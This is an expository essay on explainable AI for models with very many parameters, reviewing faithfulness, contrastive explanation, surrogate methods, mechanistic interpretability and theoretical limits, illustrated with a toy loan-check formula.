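# Can explainable AI reach its goals for models with very many interacting parameters?

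## The three questions and the models they are put to

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. This aim predates today's systems. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules written by people and could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Most AI systems today have no such rules. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts numbers inside the system until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nothing in that procedure gives any of the numbers a meaning. Researchers call the resulting system a model and its output a prediction, even when the output isn't about the future. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) uses the word "prediction" for scores, recommendations, classifications and answers.

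They interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, one of whom worked on a tool for managing sales inventory. Suppose that such a tool predicts that a boot-cut style of jeans will not sell. A shop manager can put three questions to that prediction:

1. Why did the tool make it? LIME, a method that scores how much each feature (one part of the input, here the cut) counted towards the output, would give "boot cut" as the reason.
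2. Under what conditions would it change? The designer found LIME's answer unsatisfying because it left open whether a skinny cut would have sold.
3. How confident should the manager be in it? Users of the tool, the designer reported, would want to concentrate on the cases where it was likely to err.

### Where the questions come from

The three questions summarise several longer lists, none of which has exactly these entries. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented a research programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and listed six questions that a user might ask a system: why it did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct an error. Half of the six concern reliability. None is explicitly about what change to the input would alter the output, although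 "why not something else" is close, and the programme planned to test whether users could predict what a system would do. Gunning gave correcting errors less weight than the rest, putting a "perhaps" beside it among the aims and making it extra credit in the evaluation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, introduced its draft principles with the same first question, "Why did you do that?" *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets requirements for the system, whereas Gunning listed questions from the user. The system must give evidence or reasons for its output, the intended audience must be able to understand them, and they must correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system must also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when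 it is confident enough in its output. The paper calls this last requirement "knowledge limits", and meeting it takes more than reporting a confidence figure. If a classifier of bird species receives a picture of an apple, it should indicate that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurred to identify the species, it should indicate that it found a bird but return no species name. The four principles do not require a system to state what would have changed its output.

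The fullest treatment of that question is the question bank that Liao and colleagues compiled for their interviews with designers. It has nine categories: the training data, the output, the system's performance, how the whole model works, why it made a given prediction, why it didn't make a different one, what would happen if the input changed, what it would take to get a different prediction, and what could change without affecting the prediction. The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top, and these came up for every product. They repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, and they recalled users asking only three questions about changed inputs.

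This is weak evidence that people care little about the second and third questions. It comes from designers at one company, speaking for their users. Few commercial products then offered what-if explanations, so users had little occasion to ask for them. The designers mostly objected to the performance numbers available. Users could not act on a confidence score of 67%, but knowing what kinds of mistake a system makes could change what they did next.

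Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, comes closest to the threefold version. He asks why a model predicted this and not that, how confident the model is, and how confident its user should feel. He distinguishes the confidence number a model produces from the trust its prediction deserves. He has no separate question about change, so the summary takes its second question mainly from Liao and colleagues, and its first and third from Sarkar and DARPA's list. The summary leaves out some things users ask about, such as where the training data came from and how to correct an error.

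### Parameters, layers and output probabilities

A model's parameters are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most large models are neural networks, which arrange their parameters in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters and adds up the products. It computes many such sums from the same list, using different parameters for each. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The first layer receives the input as numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, the values in a form, or lists of numbers that represent words.

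In a model that chooses among possible answers, the last layer gives one score to each. A standard formula turns the scores *z* into output probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the sales tool gives "will not sell" a score of 2 and "will sell" a score of 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Only a comparison with actual sales can show whether predictions at 0.88 are right 88% of the time, because the arithmetic does not guarantee it.

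Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral unveiled on 6 October 2026, is an example of the size of current models. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports that it has one trillion parameters. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), gives the more exact figure of 1.05 trillion, of which 52 billion are active. The model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters and a small routing component selects a few of them at each step. As a result, each step uses only about 5% of the model. Its predecessor had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Mistral describes the new model as open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the parameters. A researcher with the right hardware can therefore look up every parameter and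 still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

### Interactions, and a running example

The count of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to explain. Imagine a linear model with a billion features and a billion parameters, which multiplies each feature by its own parameter and adds up the results:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Nobody could read the full list of contributions, but each entry is correct on its own. The feature *x*₁ contributes *w*₁*x*₁ whatever the other features are, and raising it by one always raises the output by *w*₁. The model has no interactions among its inputs. An interaction is a joint effect of several features or parts that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

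A tiny model can consist of nothing else. Suppose that a lender compares two yes/no records about an applicant: whether the application form lists an existing loan (*A*) and whether a credit register lists one (*B*), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A check flags the application when the two records disagree. The formula is

*f* = *A* + *B* − 2*AB*

| *A* | *B* | *f* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | not flagged |
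| 1 | 0 | 1 | flagged |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | not flagged |

The applicant has *A* = *B* = 1, so *f* = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the check does not flag the application. Changing *A* to 0 would raise *f* to 1. For an applicant with *B* = 0, the same change to *A* would lower *f* from 1 to 0. If all four combinations are equally common, the check flags half of the applications with *A* = 1 and half of those with *A* = 0, so knowing *A* alone does not help in guessing the result, and neither does knowing *B* alone. The formula has separate terms for *A* and *B* only because yes and no are written as 1 and 0. If the same records are written as *a* and *b*, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, the formula becomes *f* = (1 − *ab*)/2, in which *a* and *b* appear only as a product.

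All three questions have short answers here. The check did not flag the application because the records agree. It would have flagged the application if either record alone had been different, but not if both had. The check always correctly shows whether the records disagree, but this is not evidence that the records are true. So a model can have an interaction and still be explainable. This one is easy to explain because it has only one interaction, between two features with plain meanings, and its whole formula is visible.

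A neural network can compute the same check in another form:

*f* = max(0, *A* + *B*) − 2 max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)

Each "max" is one unit of the first layer, with a bend that turns negative values into zero. The second layer combines the two units. For the applicant, the units have the values 2 and 1, so the second layer gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Without the bends, any number of layers would reduce to one linear formula, and no linear formula can reproduce the table above.

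In this version, both the inputs and the parameters interact. The −2 matters only when the second unit is above zero, and the −1 inside that unit determines when this happens. If training had set the −1 to −2 instead, the unit would stay at zero for all four combinations, and the original −2 outside it would have no effect. A large network has such dependencies among billions of parameters, and its units have no labels such as "the form lists a loan".

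### What a prediction is, and what it leaves out

For the lender's check, a prediction is one number for one application. Phillips and colleagues count much more as the output of an AI system, including an approved or denied loan, a list of recommended films, and the steering of an automated car. The question "why did it do that" means something different for each.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in a text and assigns an output probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Strictly, a prediction is one such step, but what a user calls the answer may consist of thousands of them, each of which depends on the words already chosen. Explaining the answer can therefore mean explaining one decisive word, such as the "no" in a reply to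 a loan applicant, or the course of a whole argument. If the software chose at random between two candidates with nearly equal probabilities, chance is part of the reason one appeared instead of the other.

Output probabilities also mean something different for a long answer. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so an answer of 1,000 steps, each at 0.99, has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. Such a low probability doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong, because many other wordings would have made the same point. A high probability for a word means that the word is likely to come next, but the resulting statement can still be false.

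A local explanation, however long, covers a single prediction or a small group of them, and a global explanation covers the model as a whole. "Both records are yes, so they agree" is local. The formula for *f* is global, and anyone who has it can work out the local explanation for each applicant. A local explanation isn't enough to work out the formula, because it may not hold for other applicants. For example, "changing *A* to no would get this application flagged" is true of the applicant with two yeses but false of the next one, whose register entry is no.

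Gunning wanted DARPA's programme to deliver both kinds: explanations of individual decisions, and an understanding of a system's overall strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. Different users tend to want different kinds. Liao and colleagues heard that global explanations were most useful to people in charge of quality control, while one designer could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about how the AI worked. Sarkar observes that "explanation" most commonly refers to individual predictions, and the three questions follow that usage. A person can have good answers to all three for one prediction and still know little about what the model will do with the next input.

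### Four views of what is achievable

One view is that very large models are intrinsically impossible to explain satisfactorily, because any explanation short enough for a person to take in must leave out nearly all of the computation. Sarkar gives a version of this argument based on compression. Another view is that the task is hard but progress is being made. DARPA based its programme on that expectation, and set out to modify neural networks so that they would learn explainable features.

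A third view is that models can be partly explained, for specific purposes. Sarkar ends up close to this view, despite his argument from compression. He expects that people will be able to satisfactorily explain some, but not all, of the behaviour of very large models. He thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, partly because so much use of AI is mundane and low-stakes. Someone can consistently hold the first view about a trillion-parameter model as a whole and the third about a single loan decision.

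The fourth view is that only models built to be explainable can give satisfactory answers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a similar position on high-stakes decisions. Phillips and colleagues report her view that people should avoid opaque models for these decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

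## What makes an answer satisfactory

Whether anyone can explain a large model satisfactorily depends partly on the standard used. Researchers have judged explanations by how accurately they describe the model, how well they match the way people explain things to each other, and what people can do with them. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, even when the whole formula is visible, as in the lender's check.

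### Faithful answers and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Suppose a clerk tells the applicant that a good repayment history kept the check from flagging the application. This is plausible, since lenders care about repayment, but false, because the check doesn't use repayment history. "The two records agree" is faithful, though some applicants might find it an odd reason.

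An explanation can be convincing and false even when no one intends to deceive. For example, researchers can train a second model on explanations that people have written, then have it explain each of the first model's predictions. Its explanations will resemble human ones, but nothing in the training requires them to reflect the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

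People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by inspecting it. If they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones. The highlights help users judge how confident to be in an output, but they don't explain it, because the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system produced it.

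Researchers therefore try to test faithfulness on the model itself. In an erasure test, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this relies on the assumption that features contribute independently. The lender's check violates that assumption. Changing either of the applicant's records changes the output, so each record passes the test as a reason for it. A researcher who erased both together would see no change and conclude that neither mattered, even though they are the check's only inputs.

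Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there will be inputs on which it departs from the model, and critics can always look for them. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and for which inputs. Their view is too pessimistic about tiny models, since "the records agree" fully describes the check's behaviour. For large models, judging faithfulness by degree is sensible, provided that whoever gives the explanation also states which inputs it covers.

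### Why this and not that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. One of his main findings is that people who ask why something happened are asking why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil and which they often leave unspoken. For example, "she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because heat would explain either choice.

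*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) formalizes this idea. It defines a contrastive cause as a pair, with one element that caused what happened but not the foil, and another that is a cause of the foil but not of what happened. Suppose the applicant asks why the check flagged a neighbour's application but not hers. If the neighbour's loan appears only on the form, the pair is "the register lists a loan" for her and "the register lists no loan" for him. If another neighbour's loan appears only in the register, the answer is about the form instead. Both answers are true of the same prediction, but no single ranking of the two records by importance could provide both.

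Contrastive explanations are also shorter. Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, one need only point out that the animal has eight legs instead of six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. That makes the contrastive standard attractive for large models, whose outputs depend on far more factors than anyone could list. It helps less when there are many interactions, because if the effect of each feature depends on hundreds of others, even the difference between two cases may take a long time to state.

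Miller reports three further findings. People expect an explanation to give one or two causes, selected from a great many, and the selection is biased, for instance towards unusual causes. They prefer causes to statistics, so "most applications like this one pass" would be a poor reason even if it were true. And they explain things in conversation, where they adapt the answer to what the listener already believes. He concludes that showing a model's chain of causes is not the same as giving an explanation, because a layperson could not interpret the chain.

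This research shows what people expect of an explanation, mostly for everyday events, but a false answer can meet all of those expectations. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to make people trust a system or act in some positive way. Jacovi and Goldberg fear this outcome in the courtroom. Selection can mislead even when every statement is true. For example, an applicant who hears only that the register lists her loan may conclude that a register entry always helps. Some questions also have no foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people who are merely curious want a plain account of how something came about.

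### Putting the explanation to use

A more practical approach is to give people an explanation and see what they can do with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe three levels of testing in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In the most demanding, experts do the real task, for example to see whether doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation. A less demanding test gives laypeople a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and measures a proxy for clarity, such as how few features an explanation mentions. They consider this appropriate mainly after experiments with people have validated the proxy.

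Two of their simplified tasks suit the lender's check. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input, and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Suppose that one clerk has heard "not flagged, because the records agree" and another "not flagged, because the form lists the loan". The second clerk would expect the check to pass everyone with *A* = 1 and flag everyone with *A* = 0:

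| *A* | *B* | Actual result | First clerk predicts | Second clerk predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not flagged | not flagged | flagged |
| 1 | 0 | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| 0 | 1 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| 1 | 1 | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |

The second clerk is right in two cases out of four, no better than chance. Yet if someone asks what would have got this applicant flagged, the second clerk will correctly suggest removing the loan from the form. A correct answer about one case is therefore poor evidence for an explanation, and the clerks have to test it on other applicants.

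Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the ways to measure how well an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. It avoids their objection to judging explanations by users' success, because the person must also predict the model's mistakes. But it tests only knowledge of the model's behaviour. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) use a light switch to distinguish functional from structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding knows that flipping the switch lights the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows about the circuit and can apply that knowledge to other circuits. The first clerk can predict every flag without knowing which of the check's two formulas the software uses, and that is enough for a loan applicant.

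Some systems need no explanation by this standard. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They say a system may not need explaining if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so well that they trust it. Explanation becomes necessary when the designers could not fully write down what they wanted, as with a "fair" loan decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty that can be calculated, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position. A confidence figure can likewise show how often a lender's model will be wrong about repayment, but not whether the model was optimized for the wrong goal.

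### Whether a false account can give understanding

According to a traditional view of scientific explanation, the explaining statements must be true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can meet this condition for a deep neural network, because even a person who examined all its parameters could not trace a particular decision through its layers. He therefore proposes understanding as the goal. Some philosophers hold that a person can understand something while relying on some false claims, as long as the central ones are true. Páez draws on Catherine Elgin, who goes further and allows that understanding may rest on idealised models that are literally false, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods".

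Much of the dispute concerns methods such as LIME, which fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the behaviour of a more complex model around a single input. Critics object that a surrogate runs a different algorithm from the original and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that LIME works much like idealised models in science, which also misrepresent their subjects but still help people understand them. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract on the same argument, adds that LIME leaves out causally unimportant features and highlights the patterns that matter, which suits people without technical training. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it simplifies the model in a way that fits its audience and purpose.

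Rudin's position is much stricter. She claims that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" (quoted in Sullivan 2024, *SIDEs*), and so rejects such models for high-stakes decisions. The reasoning is that a surrogate that matched the original model on every input could replace it, so a surrogate that serves only as an explanation must differ somewhere, and its users may not know whether it differs in their own case. Sullivan answers that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientific theories commonly include deliberate distortions. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of Rudin's alternative, inherently interpretable models. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation.

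The lender's check shows what separates a useful falsehood from a misleading one. The linear formula that best fits all four combinations, if they are equally common, is

*g* = 0.5 + 0 × *A* + 0 × *B*

It gives both records zero weight, so it leaves out everything that matters. A surrogate fitted only to the applicant's case and to changes in a single record does much better:

*h* = 2 − *A* − *B*

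This correctly gives 0 for the applicant and 1 if either record alone changes. If both records change, it gives 2, but the true value is 0. People can rely on *h* if they know it covers only single changes, but they will make a mistake if they take it for the whole rule. The idealisation defence therefore works only if the simplification keeps whatever matters for the question and its users know where it stops being accurate. Rudin's objection is strongest when nobody has checked either condition.

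People may learn little about the world even from a perfect account of a model. In a separate paper, Sullivan rejects the hypothesis that opaque models are too unlike real phenomena to help people understand them. She compares these models with the highly idealised toy models of science. In her view, weak evidence connecting the model to the world limits understanding, rather than opacity itself. The lender's check is transparent, but that is no evidence that the records are true.

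*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a close match to a model does not guarantee a good account of what is being modelled. It used a dataset of medical insurance costs and measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A small neural network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a plain linear model trained on the same data scored 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network matched its predictions closely, at 0.92, but scored only 0.67 against the actual costs, which is worse than the plain linear model. If the network had learned the true average cost for every input, the best linear fit to its predictions would also have been the best linear fit to the data, so the surrogate's lower score must come from errors in the network or in the fitting. One small network is weak evidence of how common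 this is.

### The human standard

People can rarely give a full account of their own decisions. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues ask whether critics hold machines to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. A loan officer who rejects an application gives a reason or two rather than describing the activity in her brain, and most people accept that. Miller's findings strengthen the comparison, since the reasons people give each other are few, chosen with bias and adapted to the listener.

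One reply is that people can investigate machines in ways they cannot investigate each other. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can know a network's design, training data and parameters, run any experiment on it and observe all the effects. It is therefore reasonable to expect fuller explanations of machines than of people, although researchers can have all this access and still not understand the network.

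Models and people also differ in scale and responsibility. A lender may use one model for every applicant, so a hidden error can affect everyone in the same circumstances. A loan officer, by contrast, can answer for her decisions, and colleagues can overrule her. Sokol and Flach argue that the double standard favors AI systems, because society expects decisions to be open to scrutiny and challenge but does not always hold AI systems to that. The comparison with people is a good argument against demanding a complete description of a model's computation before anyone uses it, but it does not excuse false reasons, which people do not accept from loan officers either.

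### Mechanisms inside, handles outside

Kästner and Crook argue that simplified answers to separate questions are not enough. LIME can show which features mattered for one output, but no collection of such results shows how the model works as a whole or what it will do in a new setting. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, intervening on those parts, and rebuilding the mechanism to see whether it behaves the same way.

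Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an image model. In 2021, researchers reported that CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the relevant part of the picture does not explain why the word mattered more than the fruit. The researchers found units in the network that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook would count an explanation as successful if it let experts predict and control the system in untested situations. They accept that such work takes substantial resources and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

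The two versions of the lender's check, the formula and the small network, give identical results, but a mechanistic explanation of one would be false of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume the opposite, that two models making the same predictions have the same reasoning process. An applicant doesn't need to know which mechanism produced the result, but an engineer who is about to change one of the network's parameters does.

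In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) doubt that looking inside a language model can give its users understanding. They argue that researchers have to group and label parts of the computation to make it readable, and may then mistake their own categories for the model's. They think understanding comes from using a system, and depends on stable controls whose effects users can check.

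They illustrate this with an invented clinic that decides whether to send patients with chest pain to a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, raised troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5, while a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. The threshold is 2. One patient has 1.5 points until the troponin result brings the total to 2.5, so anyone on the staff can see what changed the decision. The clinic then adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were normal, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

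Pafla and colleagues would accept the scoring rule as explainable because each edit has a defined effect. They would also accept a larger model if it had equally reliable controls. The lender's check meets this standard, since a clerk can change either record and watch the result. The clinic, however, is a thought experiment that compares a rule at its most transparent with a chatbot giving its most evasive answers. Staff could also run the chatbot again with only the troponin result changed, but the effect might differ for the next patient.

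A person can learn what every control does without learning why it has that effect, so reliable controls are not a complete explanation. Researchers may also impose their own categories on a network, which is a serious worry, but they can test for it. If they have labelled a part of the network wrongly, predictions based on the label should fail on new inputs, and so should interventions on that part.

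### A checklist for the three questions

The right standard depends on the question and on what the answer claims. A reason must be true of the model, but only a claim about the model's internal workings needs to be tested by examining those workings. A confidence figure can be useful without explaining the computation, as in the example of the fictional highlighting system. How much confidence is enough also depends on the person. Páez observes that trusting a model means deciding to act on its output, so people with different interests and tolerance for risk may reasonably make different decisions based on the same information.

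| Question | What must be true of the answer | What test would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the prediction made? | The output depended on the stated reasons, including any that act only in combination. | Change the cited features one at a time and together, and compare the results with what the explanation implies. |
| | The reasons distinguish this case from the alternative the person has in mind. | Check that the same reasons would not equally explain the alternative. |
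| | The explanation holds for a stated range of inputs. | Have people use it to predict the model's output on new inputs in that range, including those the model gets wrong. |
| | Any claim about internal workings matches the computation. | Intervene on the parts named and see whether the output changes as predicted. |
| Under what conditions would it change? | The stated change really does alter the output. | Run the model on the changed input. |
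| | Any claim that the change is the smallest possible, or that other features cannot matter, covers every relevant input. | Prove it or check every case; a sample can refute the claim but not establish it. |
| How confident should one be in it? | The stated confidence matches how often the model is right in cases of this kind. | Compare predictions with actual outcomes on cases not used in training, separately for each kind of case. |
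| | Confidence drops when the input is unlike those the model was designed for. | Give the model such inputs, like the apple shown to a classifier of birds. |
| | The answer helps people decide when to rely on the model. | Compare their decisions with and without it, counting both wrong predictions accepted and right ones rejected. |

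## Whether size alone rules out explanation

Some researchers think that a very large model's size or complexity alone prevents any explanation of it from meeting such standards. Their arguments include an observation about how much people can take in and a mathematical theorem.

### The compression argument

Sarkar starts from several studies' finding that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. The amount people can absorb stays the same as models grow, so explanations of larger models have to leave out more. He concludes that they also become further removed from the prediction. Pictures can convey more than text for the same effort, but any given form of explanation still has to leave out more as the model grows.

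In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes a similar argument about a mortgage lender whose neural network considers 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100, with the network's parameters, would be of little use to an applicant. If the lender names only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the two alone might have led to a different decision. Yampolskiy adds that no method can shorten every string of binary digits without losing information, because there are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter ones, including the empty string.

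The counting argument correctly shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but it doesn't show that the decisions of trained models are among them. An explanation also doesn't have to include everything that contributed to a decision. The applicant loses little by not hearing about the other 98 facts unless some values of those facts could have reversed the decision, in which case she should know. The lender can't tell whether this is so from the number of facts, and has to find out.

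Sarkar's version has a similar gap, because an explanation can leave out more parameters without leaving out more of what matters. Suppose an engineer adds a million units that always output zero to the network that computes the lender's check. The explanation "the two records agree" now leaves out a million more units, but it is exactly as accurate as before.

Sarkar thinks that explanation methods may never catch up with the complexity of models. He thinks this matters less than it seems, partly because many uses of AI are mundane and partly because some models were useful before anyone could explain them, or even though they were wrong. For centuries, astronomers made accurate predictions with epicycles, a system of circles upon circles around a stationary Earth. He also cites interviews and diary studies, published by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon in 2012, in which users of recommender systems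 and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations. These are reasons to think that fewer explanations are needed, but they don't help a loan applicant who needs one. Sarkar himself notes that the same general-purpose model may do both low-risk and high-risk work.

### Three barriers

In *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, Tan and Liu (2025) argue that better techniques will not remove the difficulty of explaining foundation models. These are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data for many uses. Tan and Liu name three barriers: scale, sensitivity, and the untraceable influence of training data. They phrase many of the crucial steps in their argument as questions and don't answer them.

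Tan and Liu ask whether a person, or a tool with far fewer parameters than the model, can truly explain a system with trillions of parameters. They conclude that scale "fundamentally prohibits" understandable accounts, but they give no proof. They do argue that using a larger model to explain a smaller one fails, because the larger model would then need its own explanation, and so on without end. But people can test an explanation without understanding its source. For example, a clerk can test "not flagged, because the records agree" on new applicants, whether it came from a colleague or a trillion-parameter model.

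A model's sensitivity is a better argument against explaining it than its size. A small change in wording can change a language model's output, while methods such as LIME typically produce one fixed set of scores for each input. If the output changes sharply for very similar inputs, those scores may reflect a quirk of one input. This is a good reason to distrust explanations that are presented as holding more widely than they do, but it doesn't show that sensitive models have no explanation. For example, a lender's check could use 1,000 yes/no records and flag an application if the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one record would reverse the result, and all 1,000 records interact, but that one-sentence rule describes the check completely.

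Tan and Liu illustrate sensitivity with the "reversal curse", a finding published in 2024 that language models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". They attribute this failure to a reliance on surface patterns and on the direction in which the training text states a fact. That is a short, general explanation of a mistake that large models made, so the reversal curse is an odd illustration of why such models cannot be explained. Tan and Liu then ask how methods that divide a network into parts could explain abilities that arise from the whole, and again leave the question open.

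The case for the third barrier is more developed. Training examples affect a model jointly, their order matters, and later examples can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. People also can't read all the data. Sarkar estimates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Tan and Liu say that calculating one example's exact contribution is "probably" infeasible, but they don't prove it.

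The difficulty also lies mainly in explaining how a model came to be as it is. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water, ignoring the valley. The comparison is fair if an applicant asks why a lender's model learned to count her postcode against her. But if she asks whether her postcode affected the decision, an engineer can change the postcode and rerun the model, without any training data.

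Tan and Liu recommend relying more on extensive testing, measures of uncertainty and open reporting of known failures. That would help people decide how confident to be in a prediction, but it would not explain why the model made it.

### A theorem about surprise and length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, offer a proof. Earlier impossibility results applied to particular methods, such as those that divide credit among features, but theirs applies to any explanation that someone can write down. It concerns a model that receives an input *x* and gives a probability to every possible output. The theorem relates three quantities, all measured in bits:

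- **Surprise** is −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*), where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the true answer *y*. A probability of 1/8 means a surprise of 3 bits, and certainty means zero. The lower the average surprise, the better the model.
- **The length of a completely faithful explanation** is *L* × |*e*|. The explanation *e* is a text from which a fixed program can calculate, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to each possible output for *x*. |*e*| is its number of characters, and *L* is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for basic English text.
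- **Complexity**, *C*(*y*|*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A million random digits have a high one.

For every model, input and answer, the theorem states that

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

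where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the answer. Apart from *c* and the small logarithmic term, surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least as large as the complexity of the answer. A second part of the theorem states the same for averages over many inputs and answers.

The proof uses the explanation to describe the answer. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every output and divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to those probabilities. Pointing to the segment for *y* takes about as many bits as the surprise, because a shorter segment takes more digits to locate. Together, the explanation and the pointer produce *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does this. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark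 where the explanation ends and the pointer begins.

Suppose the true answer is a long document with a complexity of 100,000 bits, and the model's surprisal for it is 30,000 bits. Ignoring *c*, the explanation has to supply the remaining 70,000 bits, less about 32 for the logarithmic term. That leaves about 69,968 bits, or about 10,000 characters at 7 bits each.

Suzuki and Wang call their result a quadrilemma because four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand the explanation. They use shortness as a stand-in for understandability, since nobody can understand a text that is too long to read. An open-weight model's parameters, together with the code that runs the model, are a completely faithful explanation. They calculate that a person reading day and night for a year would get through about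 4 billion bits. At that rate, reading the 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4, at 4 bits each, would take more than 1,000 years.

They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. The alternative is to replace the model with a simpler surrogate, which performs worse.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out less than the word "quadrilemma" suggests. Most of the limits below follow from the theorem's definitions, although Suzuki and Wang do not state them explicitly.

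The inequality doesn't include the number of parameters. The bound depends on the complexity of the answer, which can't be much more than the answer's length, because a program can store the answer and print it. The document in the example must therefore have at least about 14,000 characters, more than the 10,000 the theorem requires of the explanation. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed Suzuki and Wang cite, a person could read those 10,000 characters in less than ten minutes. The shortest faithful explanation may be far longer, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. A global explanation has to be at least about as long as the longest local one. A much higher bound on its length would require treating a large batch of questions and answers as a single case.

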